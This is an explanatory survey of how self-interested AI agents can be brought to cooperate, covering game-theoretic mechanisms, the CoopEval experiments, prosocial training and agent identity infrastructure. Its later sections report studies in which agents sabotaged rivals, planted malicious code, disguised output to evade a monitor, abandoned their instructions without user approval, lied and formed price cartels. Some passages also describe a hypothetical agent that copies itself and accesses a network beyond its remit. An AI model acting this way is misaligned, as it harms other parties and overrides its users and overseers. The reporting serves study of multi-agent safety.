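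The payments could also come from a third party, though this would no longer strictly be a cooperation mechanism. Baumann built a planning agent that learned to reward and punish other learning agents by predicting how they would adjust. With the planner, agents that would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate. In some games they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off, while in others they still needed payments, although the amounts shrank over time.

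All of this depends on someone being able to make a defector pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is plausible on commercial platforms that already charge for API calls or tokens, because the operator can adjust the bill. Open-source frameworks and decentralised systems often have no authority that could collect the money. Contracts therefore suit a marketplace with an operator much better than the open tier, where an agent may have no way to recover a debt from a stranger.

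Software can enforce some contracts. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested this in a board game where each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, apart from a few green ones. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but they can break these promises. Six language models each played against a copy of themselves. Pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score without contracts, and 89% when they could negotiate a contract that a program then carried out.

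Contracts in ordinary language did worse than coded contracts, and worse than no contract. At each turn, a separate model acting as judge read the negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered the move. On boards where each agent needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish, so the judge does not seem to have been the main problem. But agents with a contract in ordinary language made only about half as many further trades as those with a coded one, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed.

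An agent that sets the terms of a contract can make them favor its own user. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's assistant could refuse to sign unless B's assistant also paid it a fee of 0.9 points, which would make the payoffs from cooperation 2.9 and 1.1. B's user would still do better than with no contract, so a loyal assistant might accept. Something similar happened in the board game when Wyse and colleagues let agents promise each other part of their final scores. On boards where only one agent needed help, the terms paid just one side in 39% of games, and take-it-or-leave-it offers worked well for the agent that could manage alone.

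Finally, a contract can only cover what its authors foresee, and this limits what contracts can achieve without some goodwill.

### A shared guarantee and its limit

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game with an equilibrium *s*\* and another combination of actions *a* that every player strictly prefers to *s*\*. In the prisoner's dilemma, *s*\* is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation. Under mediation or contracts, the players can achieve the payoffs of *a* in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and the fuller form of reputation if δ is high enough.

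In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points reached only after someone has deviated, so no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. For the simple form of reputation, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker result, for ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which threats need not be credible.

The proof applies the idea of grim trigger to each mechanism. Everyone plays *a*, and if anyone departs from the plan, everyone switches to *s*\*. With a mediator, for example, everyone proposes the same mediator, approves only that one and delegates to it. If a different mediator wins the vote, they all play *s*\*.

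Universal defection is still an equilibrium of all these games, and the theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. If B's assistant always defects in the repeated game, A's can do no better than to defect too. If B's assistant refuses to delegate and takes all it can, A's gets 1 point whether it delegates or takes. If B's assistant refuses to sign, A's signature has no effect.

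The mechanisms differ in how much an assistant risks by trying for the better outcome. An assistant loses nothing if it delegates to the mediator, or if it signs a contract that the other refuses. In the repeated game, an assistant that starts by holding back loses a point if its partner defects. An agent that is unsure whether its partner will cooperate therefore has more reason to try mediation or a contract.

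### Programs that read each other

An agent can also make a credible commitment by letting the other side read its code. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, a program Tennenholtz devised in 2004. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2 points. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's CliqueBot defects. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

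CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in the other program makes it defect. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. When two such programs meet and the permitted proofs are long enough, both find a proof and cooperate, even though it seems circular for each to cooperate only after proving that the other will. A program that only appears cooperative cannot exploit them, because no sound proof exists that it will cooperate.

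Program equilibrium does not ensure a fair split. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more general result, that suitable programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. For example, A's program could cooperate 60% of the time while B's always cooperates, with each defecting if the other's code differs from what they agreed. A would average 2.4 points and B 1.2. B would still lose by withdrawing, since it would get at most 1.

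Reading code has been difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the leading programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable. Language models may be better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language-model agents write Python strategies that read and respond to each other's code. But only the submitted strategy is readable. An agent that decides each step by running a large model has no short program to show, and its owner may allow others to query it without revealing how it works.

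A looser alternative is to give agents only a score for how similar their decisions tend to be. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments with such scores. According to Tewolde's summary in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, models generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from meaningful tests or was arbitrary. A false score could therefore lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that intends to defect.

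### The CoopEval experiments

CoopEval tests whether language models reach the cooperative equilibria that the theorem makes possible. Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, which they count as two models. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the shared-API example.
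- The public goods game was the one that Willis and colleagues used, but with three players and a pot multiplied by 1.5 instead of doubled.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, each seller got that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller got the lower price plus 2, and the other got the lower price minus 2. Undercutting by one step always pays unless the other seller is already at 2, so careful reasoning leads both down to 2.
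- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with the other, who decided whether to share the returns. Cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each 4, but the second player could get 20 by keeping the returns of a full investment.

The researchers ran every combination of models three times for each game and mechanism, except under the reputation mechanism, where partners have to vary. This produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the repeated games, the models saw the last three rounds and learned that there was an 80% chance of another round. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a design and then voted for any number of the proposals. The most popular design won, but each model could still decline to use it.

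To compare games, Tewolde and colleagues set the payoff from universal defection to 0 and the payoff from universal cooperation to 1. The average score is thus the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved:

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, simple form | 32% | not measured |
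| Reputation, fuller form | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The models had been told to serve their own interests, and they might act differently by default. With a mechanism, the same instruction often led them to cooperate. Their written reasoning mostly referred to their own payoff and to equilibrium play, so they seem to have understood why cooperating was in their interest.

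The results behind these averages varied widely by game and by model. Repetition recovered about 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the public goods game, where a player deals with two others at once. Under mediation, Claude and both versions of Gemini scored above 85%, while GPT-4o scored 24%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

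Letting the agents write the contract terms worked better than one might expect, because one good proposal is often enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals would have done so.

### Replicator dynamics

An average over six equally common models may poorly represent a real market, where users switch to agents that earn more. Replicator dynamics simulates such switching. It starts with an equal share of each model. At every step, it calculates each model's average payoff against the current population, then increases the shares of models with above-average payoffs and reduces the rest. Tewolde and colleagues ran the simulation for 1,000 steps.

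Suppose half the agents in a population always cooperate, half always defect, and each match is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator averages 1 point, because it gets 2 points against another cooperator and 0 against a defector. A defector averages 2 points. Tewolde and colleagues update each strategy's share of the population by multiplying it by *e* to the power of 0.1 times the strategy's average payoff, then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. After one step, defectors make up 52.5% of the population, and they eventually take over.

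Repeating the game can make cooperation spread instead of defection. Suppose grim-trigger players replace the cooperators, and each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. A grim-trigger player cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Two grim-trigger players average 2 points per round, and two defectors average 1. When a defector meets a grim-trigger player, the defector averages 1.4 and the grim-trigger player 0.8. In an evenly split population, grim-trigger players therefore average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, so grim trigger spreads.

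The same happened in CoopEval. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o lost its share because it sometimes cooperated, and the score fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, models that cooperated well with each other displaced the weaker ones, and the scores rose to between 99% and 100%. The researchers could not run this test for reputation, because partners changed every round and so there was no meaningful table of how each model fares against each of the others.

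These figures are not a forecast that any population will become cooperative. The simulation selected among six fixed models and could not produce a new one that specialises in exploiting the others. The outcome also depends on the starting population. In the grim-trigger example, conditional cooperators spread only if they make up more than a quarter of it. Below that share, they meet too many defectors, and defection takes over.

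### Why reputation did poorly

Reputation has similar theoretical support to repetition, but it recovered roughly half as much of the gain or less. Even the simple form of reputation achieved about two thirds of the possible gain in the trust game, but only about 4% in the traveller's dilemma.

One reason is that the models struggled to interpret the records. They expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of their decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism. They also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and they defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time. Agents have little reason to earn a good record when others punish bad records but don't reward good ones.

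The fuller form should have helped agents tell punishment from cheating, but its long nested histories seem to have confused the models further. Agents cooperated more when histories were shorter. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple form, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9.

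Under reputation, the models also had no shared rule for judging a record, so each had to decide for itself which defections were justified. Mediation and contracts, by contrast, included a vote on one common plan. Tewolde therefore cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations and that another version of reputation might do better. A designer could, for example, openly state the rule for determining standing and show each agent's standing as a single label.

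### From small games to a marketplace

The games in CoopEval leave out much of what makes cooperation difficult in an open system. Every player knows the payoffs, which include everything it is supposed to care about. The software always carries out mediators' plans and contracts. The games also have no outsiders, so two sellers who keep their prices high would count as cooperating successfully. The neutral action labels did not fully disguise the games. In one published transcript, Gemini identifies its task as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

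In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tried similar mechanisms in a richer setting. Eighteen agents each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. The researchers gradually added programs that always cheated, up to a total of 16. Over the whole run, the honest agents averaged 1,556 points with a mediator, 1,209 with messages alone, 1,130 with contracts and 1,105 with a public reputation score.

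Messages alone did surprisingly well, but even in this condition the agents kept the same neighbours throughout and remembered how each had behaved. They were therefore playing a repeated dilemma rather than a one-off one, and the other mechanisms could help only by adding something to repeated play.

Contracts mainly added work. Agents had to propose, review and sign each one, and they completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they only exchanged messages. They also broke 21% of the signed contracts that came due, although the penalty was twice the value of a traded unit to its consumer. The mediator took one step to use and cost nothing, and agents chose it for 58% of trades.

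Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small shortfalls for contracts (about 7%) and reputation (about 9%) may be due to chance. The mediator's 29% lead over messages alone is more convincing. In a later test of the mediator, they replaced the cheating programs with language models instructed to sabotage the market. The simplest saboteurs raised the honest agents' total by 14%, which Ng and Shen attribute to the extra trade these saboteurs brought. The most effective saboteurs lowered the total by 13%, but the honest agents still gained on average in every round.

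Together with CoopEval, this evidence makes mediation the best supported of the four mechanisms for agents that serve only their own users, provided that a trustworthy operator exists. The case for contracts depends more on how easy they are to sign and enforce. Both conclusions rest on older models, since CoopEval and the two later studies of contracts and markets all used models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models might handle reputation records better, but they might also get around mediators or contracts in ways that these models missed.

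## Building agents that care about others' welfare

Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts change what is in an agent's interest but leave the agent selfish. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) use the economic theory of incomplete contracts to argue that this approach has a limit, because no contract can provide for everything that might happen and selfish agents exploit the gaps. They propose building prosocial agents, which give weight to others' welfare as well as their own goals.

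### Situations that a contract cannot distinguish

Suppose the two assistants that share an API sign a contract limiting each to 50 calls a minute. On most nights, the service could handle 100 from each. On a bad night, when some servers are down, more than 20 calls a minute from each slows the service for both. Both assistants can tell immediately when it's a bad night, but neither can prove it to the program that enforces the contract.

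The argument begins with this limit on what a contract can express. Huang and colleagues group the possible states of the world into cells, and a rule must apply in the same way to every state in a cell. Good and bad nights share a cell here because the contract's terms can depend on the number of calls but not on the state of the servers, which can't be verified.

The argument also assumes that the best joint action varies within a cell. The assistants should each make 100 calls on a good night and 20 on a bad one, so any fixed limit is wrong on some nights. Huang and colleagues call such a cell incontractible.

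A generous limit does not have to cause a loss, because the assistants could make fewer calls than it allows. The last premise is that selfish agents will not always hold back. Whatever rule the designer picks, there is some chance of a state in which the best joint action is not an equilibrium. Under the 50-call limit, for example, each assistant gains on a bad night by making all 50 calls, whatever the other does. A 20-call limit would prevent this but waste capacity on every good night.

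Selfish agents therefore achieve less than the maximum welfare on average under every rule the contract language can express, because they fall short of it in some states and cannot exceed it in others.

The last premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument depends on how often that premise is true. Huang and colleagues prove that it holds in two situations where defection is the dominant action. In one, defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, so any fine falls equally on both and cannot change which benefits the agent more. In the other, everyone can see the defection but penalties are limited. For example, if an agent can gain 10 points by defecting and the largest possible fine is 8, it will defect.

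Neither result shows that the loss is large. The guaranteed minimum is the probability of the rarest state times the smallest loss a wrong action can cause, and this product may be close to zero.

### The weight λ

Huang and colleagues define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

V = u + λW,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all the parties including itself, and λ is zero or more. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish.

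In the prisoner's dilemma over the API, if B holds back, A gets V = 2 + 4λ by holding back and 3 + 3λ by taking all it can. If B takes all it can, A gets 3λ by holding back and 1 + 2λ by taking. In both cases, holding back gives A a higher V when λ exceeds 1. Because *W* includes A's own payoff, this means A must value a point for B's user more than half as much as a point for its own user.

The threshold depends on the game. In the public goods game with a doubled pot, an agent contributes once λ exceeds the net cost of contributing, 1 − 2/*n*, which is 0.5 with four players and about 0.97 with 64.

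With a large enough λ, the best joint action becomes an equilibrium in every state, provided that any departure from it lowers the total and the agents can tell which state they are in. On a bad night, prosocial assistants would cut back to 20 calls without a clause requiring it. If they could not recognise a bad night, caring about each other would not help. Prosocial assistants would also need a looser contract than selfish ones, because a 50-call limit would stop them from using the full capacity on good nights.

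The results of maximising *W* depend on whose payoffs it includes. Two shops that care only about themselves and each other would keep prices high, so *W* has to include their customers. Maximising a total can also be unfair, since the total doesn't reflect how the payoffs are distributed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoid it in their experiments by using games in which the outcome with the highest total is also the fairest.

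### Experiments with hidden effort

To create something that contracts could not cover, Huang and colleagues added a hidden choice between high and low effort to each action in two social dilemmas. Applying their formula to the API payoffs, and multiplying by 12 to remove fractions, gives the following table for two agents whose contract already forces them to cooperate:

| | B makes a high effort | B makes a low effort |
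|---|---|---|
| A makes a high effort | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| A makes a low effort | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

A does better to slack if B works hard, and to work hard if B slacks. In each equilibrium without randomisation, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43 points instead of the 44 they would get if both worked hard. Without a contract, both would defect and total only 20. In this example, a good contract therefore recovers nearly all the welfare. Prosociality can add only the last point, and only if λ is above 2, because slacking gains an agent 2 points and lowers the pair's total by only 1.

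The models in the experiment did much worse than these equilibria. Five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B) each played against a copy of themselves in 30 scenarios per game, such as two retail chains deciding how to introduce AI. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest no such instruction. Some pairs could first negotiate an agreement, which was either unenforced or turned into code that changed their actions or payoffs. The table shows how often pairs reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort:

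| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Contract enforced by code | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, prosocial pairs reached the best outcome about 60 percentage points more often than selfish ones. Without the hidden choice, the difference was only 16 points, which could be due to chance. This fits the prediction that prosociality matters most where contracts have gaps. The scores exaggerate the harm of selfishness, because a pair that narrowly misses the best outcome counts as a failure. Selfish pairs with an enforced contract earned 63% of the payoff that prosocial pairs earned without one.

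The column for agents with no instruction gives less support to the paper's conclusion that developers will have to make models prosocial deliberately. When these agents played without contracts or hidden effort, Huang and colleagues estimated a λ of at least about 4 for GPT-4o and close to zero for the other four models. But agreeing on a plan achieved most of what the prosocial instruction did. Once the models had negotiated an agreement, they usually kept it and also made a high effort, even though they knew that nobody would enforce it.

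A second experiment used a fishing game that lasted up to 12 months. Five agents shared a lake holding up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month, up to that limit. Each agent could sustainably take 10 tons a month, for a total of 600 tons over the year. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and kept the lake productive for about four months longer. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 32 tons.

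Enforced contracts did not increase the catch, mainly because the agents set catch limits too low. In one run, GPT-4o agents restricted themselves to 1.5 tons each until the stock recovered to 75 tons. Agents also revised inefficient contracts in only 12% of the months when a revision would have helped. These losses come from badly written contracts, not from the limits on contract language that the theorem describes.

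In both experiments, the prosocial agents were prompted to maximise the group's total, which corresponds to an infinite λ. Such an agent gives its own user no priority over strangers, so few people would choose to deploy it. The results do not show whether a model can reliably act on a moderate λ, such as 1.5.

### Ways around the theorem

The theorem does not apply if contracts can distinguish every relevant state or if penalties have no upper limit. For example, if low effort makes a visible outage even slightly more likely, a large enough fine for outages will deter it. But careful agents would sometimes pay the fine too, and few users could afford it.

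The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper objection in 1999. People who cannot describe future events may still be able to forecast how much they will gain or lose, and write a contract in those terms. This requires that the parties be able to commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed that assumption for human parties. The assumption may be more realistic for AI agents, since a program can lock in an agreement more firmly than a firm can.

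Exploitation is a more practical problem. An agent with λ above 1 cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma whatever its partner does, so its user loses out whenever the partner is selfish. Users who notice this will switch agents, and prosocial agents will become rarer, just as unconditional cooperators did in the replicator dynamics simulation. In the fishing game, a single selfish agent could cause the lake's fish stock to collapse.

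Huang and colleagues also prove that in strict dilemmas, where an agent always does better by defecting, everyone is better off if all agents cooperate than if all are selfish. But each user does best by deploying a selfish agent while others deploy prosocial ones, so the choice of which agent to deploy is itself a prisoner's dilemma. They suggest that agents verify that a counterparty is prosocial before dealing with it, perhaps by inspecting its code. A prompt would be easy to inspect, but an agent could show one prompt and run on another.

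### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Dispositions matter most where agents can harm each other and no rules cover the situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert the same Python service backend into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and watched each group for up to four hours.

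All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

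Anthropic classified a run as ending in force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in truce if all three agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in force or never reached a settlement.

The classification records only how a run ended, so these results do not show that restraint comes with capability. In some runs, Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview locked the other agents out first, then restored their access and made peace. A more capable model can also use force sooner and more effectively. Anthropic concludes that prosociality does not automatically increase with other abilities. The models differed in their training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the improvement.

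In many truces, the agents did what an owner would hope for: they apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide. In several runs, however, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their instructions. This ended the fighting, but no user had approved the contest.

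The formula for V would not have resolved this conflict by itself, because an agent can maximise total welfare only if it knows what the people affected want. None of the three agents knew which language the owners would choose if they discovered the mistake, so an agent that cared about the owners would have stopped to ask them.

### Training agents to cooperate

Prompting is the simplest way to make an agent prosocial, but developers can also train the disposition into the model. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Only Align Once*, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two teams of five agents play ten rounds. In each round, each team discusses whether to cooperate and then takes a majority vote.

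The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They kept examples in which it chose to cooperate and justified this by appealing to the common good, whatever the other team had done. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on these examples, adjusting its weights to make similar responses more likely.

Teams of unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one member with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6%. Five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31% of rounds, so the gain came from the content of the examples. The trained agent's influence came mostly from its arguments. When it could announce its vote but not explain it, cooperation fell to 38%.

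The training also carried over to a survival simulation in which 100 agents had to trade sugar and spice. Even when prompted to exploit others, trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents. But every agent in that trained population had been trained, so the result does not show how they would fare among exploiters. In mixed populations, unmodified agents began to trade well with each other only when half the population was trained, probably because each conversation reached just one partner.

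Unmodified agents continued to cooperate to some extent after the trained ones left. In teams that had reached stable cooperation with three trained members, the cooperation rate fell from 100% to 82.5% after unmodified agents replaced them. Harmful dispositions spread in the same way. When Hsing and colleagues trained an agent to argue for defection and placed it among Llama agents, cooperation dropped from 62% to 13%. In an open system, where anyone can introduce an agent, saboteurs can therefore use persuasion too.

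The choice of training examples creates another weakness. Hsing and colleagues removed reasoning that called for retaliation, but the threat of retaliation protects cooperators in repeated games. A selfish agent can exploit an agent that has learned to cooperate whatever the other side does.

### Side effects of competitive training

Training agents to resist exploitation has its own risks. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses and try to make the most money. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models in the simulation lied, threatened rivals, refused refunds and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, and left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

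Anderson writes that the misconduct then disappeared, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. The company found no deception like that of the earlier models. Opus 4.8 also made less money than its predecessors.

The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs suggests this may be partly because Fable 5 interacted with other agents more.

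Cartels are also a form of cooperation, which is a reason not to treat cooperativeness as a single quality that training can increase. Anderson points out that cooperative training can go wrong too. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI believes they deferred to the group partly because they had been trained to work as subordinates of other agents. If training instead rewards agents for their individual share of a joint result, they may learn to claim credit for others' work or hide their own.

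### Agents trained as if alone

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) traces such problems to the usual way of developing AI. Developers train a model on fixed data, refine it against a fixed measure of reward and test it on fixed benchmarks, as if the world did not react to the model. But after release, people change their habits, organisations change their rules and other AI systems adapt in response.

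Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a Friday evening in San Francisco when three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, prices rise to match the apparent demand, and tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. Each system does what its developers trained it to do, but the patterns it learned to exploit disappear once everyone responds to them. Trivedi and colleagues expect this to get worse as systems become more capable, because stronger exploitation gives others more reason to adapt.

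Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable AI cannot simply rely on predicting how others will respond, because large-scale deployment creates situations with no precedent in past data, and people may change their behaviour because they know a system is predicting it. Even a perfect prediction would not give the system the right to decide for everyone affected.

Another objection is that competition will weed out uncooperative agents. Trivedi and colleagues reply that this requires repeated dealings between identifiable partners, some form of punishment, and enough time for selection to work before the damage is done. In CoopEval, selection favoured cooperation when the game included a suitable mechanism and defection when it did not, which supports their reply.

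The claim that conventional training is unlikely to produce cooperative agents is harder to defend in full. Hsing and colleagues taught a model to cooperate by fine-tuning it on a fixed set of examples, a method of the kind Trivedi and colleagues criticise, and the model also cooperated in a different game. The models in Huang and colleagues' experiment kept unenforced agreements without any prosocial instruction. But the other agents in these experiments were not learning to exploit the models. Trivedi and colleagues recommend evaluations in which the other parties adapt to the system under test. A cooperative agent would then play many rounds against agents that learn how to exploit it.

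## Identity, track records and liability

Reputation and the threat of retaliation work only if agents can recognise those that have cheated. In an open system, a cheater can come back under a new name.

### Identity, authorisation and accountability

Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that sends an agent to negotiate for server hardware and lets it spend up to $20,000. Partway through, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

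An agent's identity is what lets others recognise it as the same party from one encounter to the next, such as a unique number linked to its owner. Authentication means checking a claimed identity, for example with a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Authorisation is permission to do a specific thing, such as spending up to a limit. Reputation is what others conclude about a party from its past dealings. Accountability means that a person or organisation must answer for an action, by explaining it, putting it right or paying for the harm.

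Even if the seller had authenticated the buyer's agent and found a spotless record, the purchase would still have been unauthorised. To prevent this, the agent needed to check its limit again just before committing. Accountability can also fail even when a court knows which company caused a loss, because the court may recover nothing if the company is bankrupt or abroad.

### Agents that copy, split and vanish

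Systems for identifying people rely on each person having one body. A person has one face, can be in only one place at a time and cannot easily get a second passport. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish.

In one hypothetical case, a user asks Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude creates 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT and sends small Qwen agents to examine the router. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the Claude instance that approved the connection.

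Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an action to the human behind it, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. An investigator might trace all 18 Claudes to one user, and so establish their thin identity, without being able to say whether they were one agent or 18.

A track record is hard to interpret without thick identity. Copies of one model may behave differently, and if an owner replaces an agent's model, the new one may not behave as the old one did. The record is then better evidence of how carefully the owner chooses and supervises agents than of how the current agent will act.

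### The price of a new name

Suppose an agent meets a new partner each round, and partners trust newcomers. Honest dealing earns 2 points a round and cheating earns 3. After each round there is a 0.8 probability of another, so an honest agent can expect to play five rounds and earn 10 points in total.

If names are permanent and nobody deals with a known cheater, an agent that cheats in the first round gets 3 points and nothing afterwards. If it can change its name freely, it can return as a trusted newcomer after each cheat and earn 3 points every round, or 15 in total. Cheating then earns more than cooperating, however likely another round is.

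Now suppose the next name costs *F* points. Cheating gains 1 point immediately and costs *F* if there is another round, so it stops being profitable when

1 − 0.8*F* ≤ 0, or *F* ≥ 1.25.

At a fee of 1.25, a serial cheater expects to buy four more names for 5 points, which cancels its entire gain.

The fee has to apply to an agent's first name too, because nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheater with a new name. An honest agent that stays for five rounds keeps 8.75 of its 10 points after the fee. One that wants a single deal keeps only 0.75 of its 2 points, and it would stay away if the deal were worth 1 point.

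Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for online auctions and forums and showed that differences in wealth make it worse. If money matters a hundredth as much to a rich participant as to an ordinary one, the fee in this example has to rise from 1.25 to 125 to deter the rich participant, far more than the 10 points an ordinary honest newcomer can hope to earn.

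The alternative is to keep names free and distrust newcomers, who have to accept bad treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that, for large groups in which people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium with free names achieves substantially more cooperation than this. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same 0.8 chance of another round, treating newcomers this way loses about a ninth of the value of full cooperation. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would lose less in theory, but a single malicious participant could then keep everyone suspicious of newcomers.

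Friedman and Resnick propose pseudonyms that people cannot swap for new ones. An intermediary issues each person at most one pseudonym per marketplace or forum, without learning what it is. They compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes the new name on a sheet of paper and seals it inside, and the intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside. The carbon copies the signature onto the sheet, so others can later verify the name but not trace it to the applicant.

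For AI agents, such a certificate would have to go to the principal, since an agent could copy itself and apply again. Reid and colleagues likewise suggest at most one root credential per human principal. This limit would also help against Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many identities, for example to praise itself in a reputation system. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but a reputation system that treated each agent as an independent source would be easy to manipulate.

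### Infrastructure outside the agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need external infrastructure as well as good training, just as road safety requires traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driving lessons. It defines "agent infrastructure" as the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents affect the world. This infrastructure is meant to attribute actions, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

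Attribution begins with identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links an agent to them, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Certificates can add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether a human reviews its actions. An agent ID identifies one running instance and can carry these certificates. It can also link a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

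A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The company TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without any checks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because the operators of the worst sites had the most reason to want it.

Infrastructure for interaction includes message protocols, commitment devices such as escrow, and oversight layers that let a person stop an action before it takes effect. A website could also offer agents a separate channel. If a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that channel and keep serving human visitors, although some agents might switch to the pages meant for humans.

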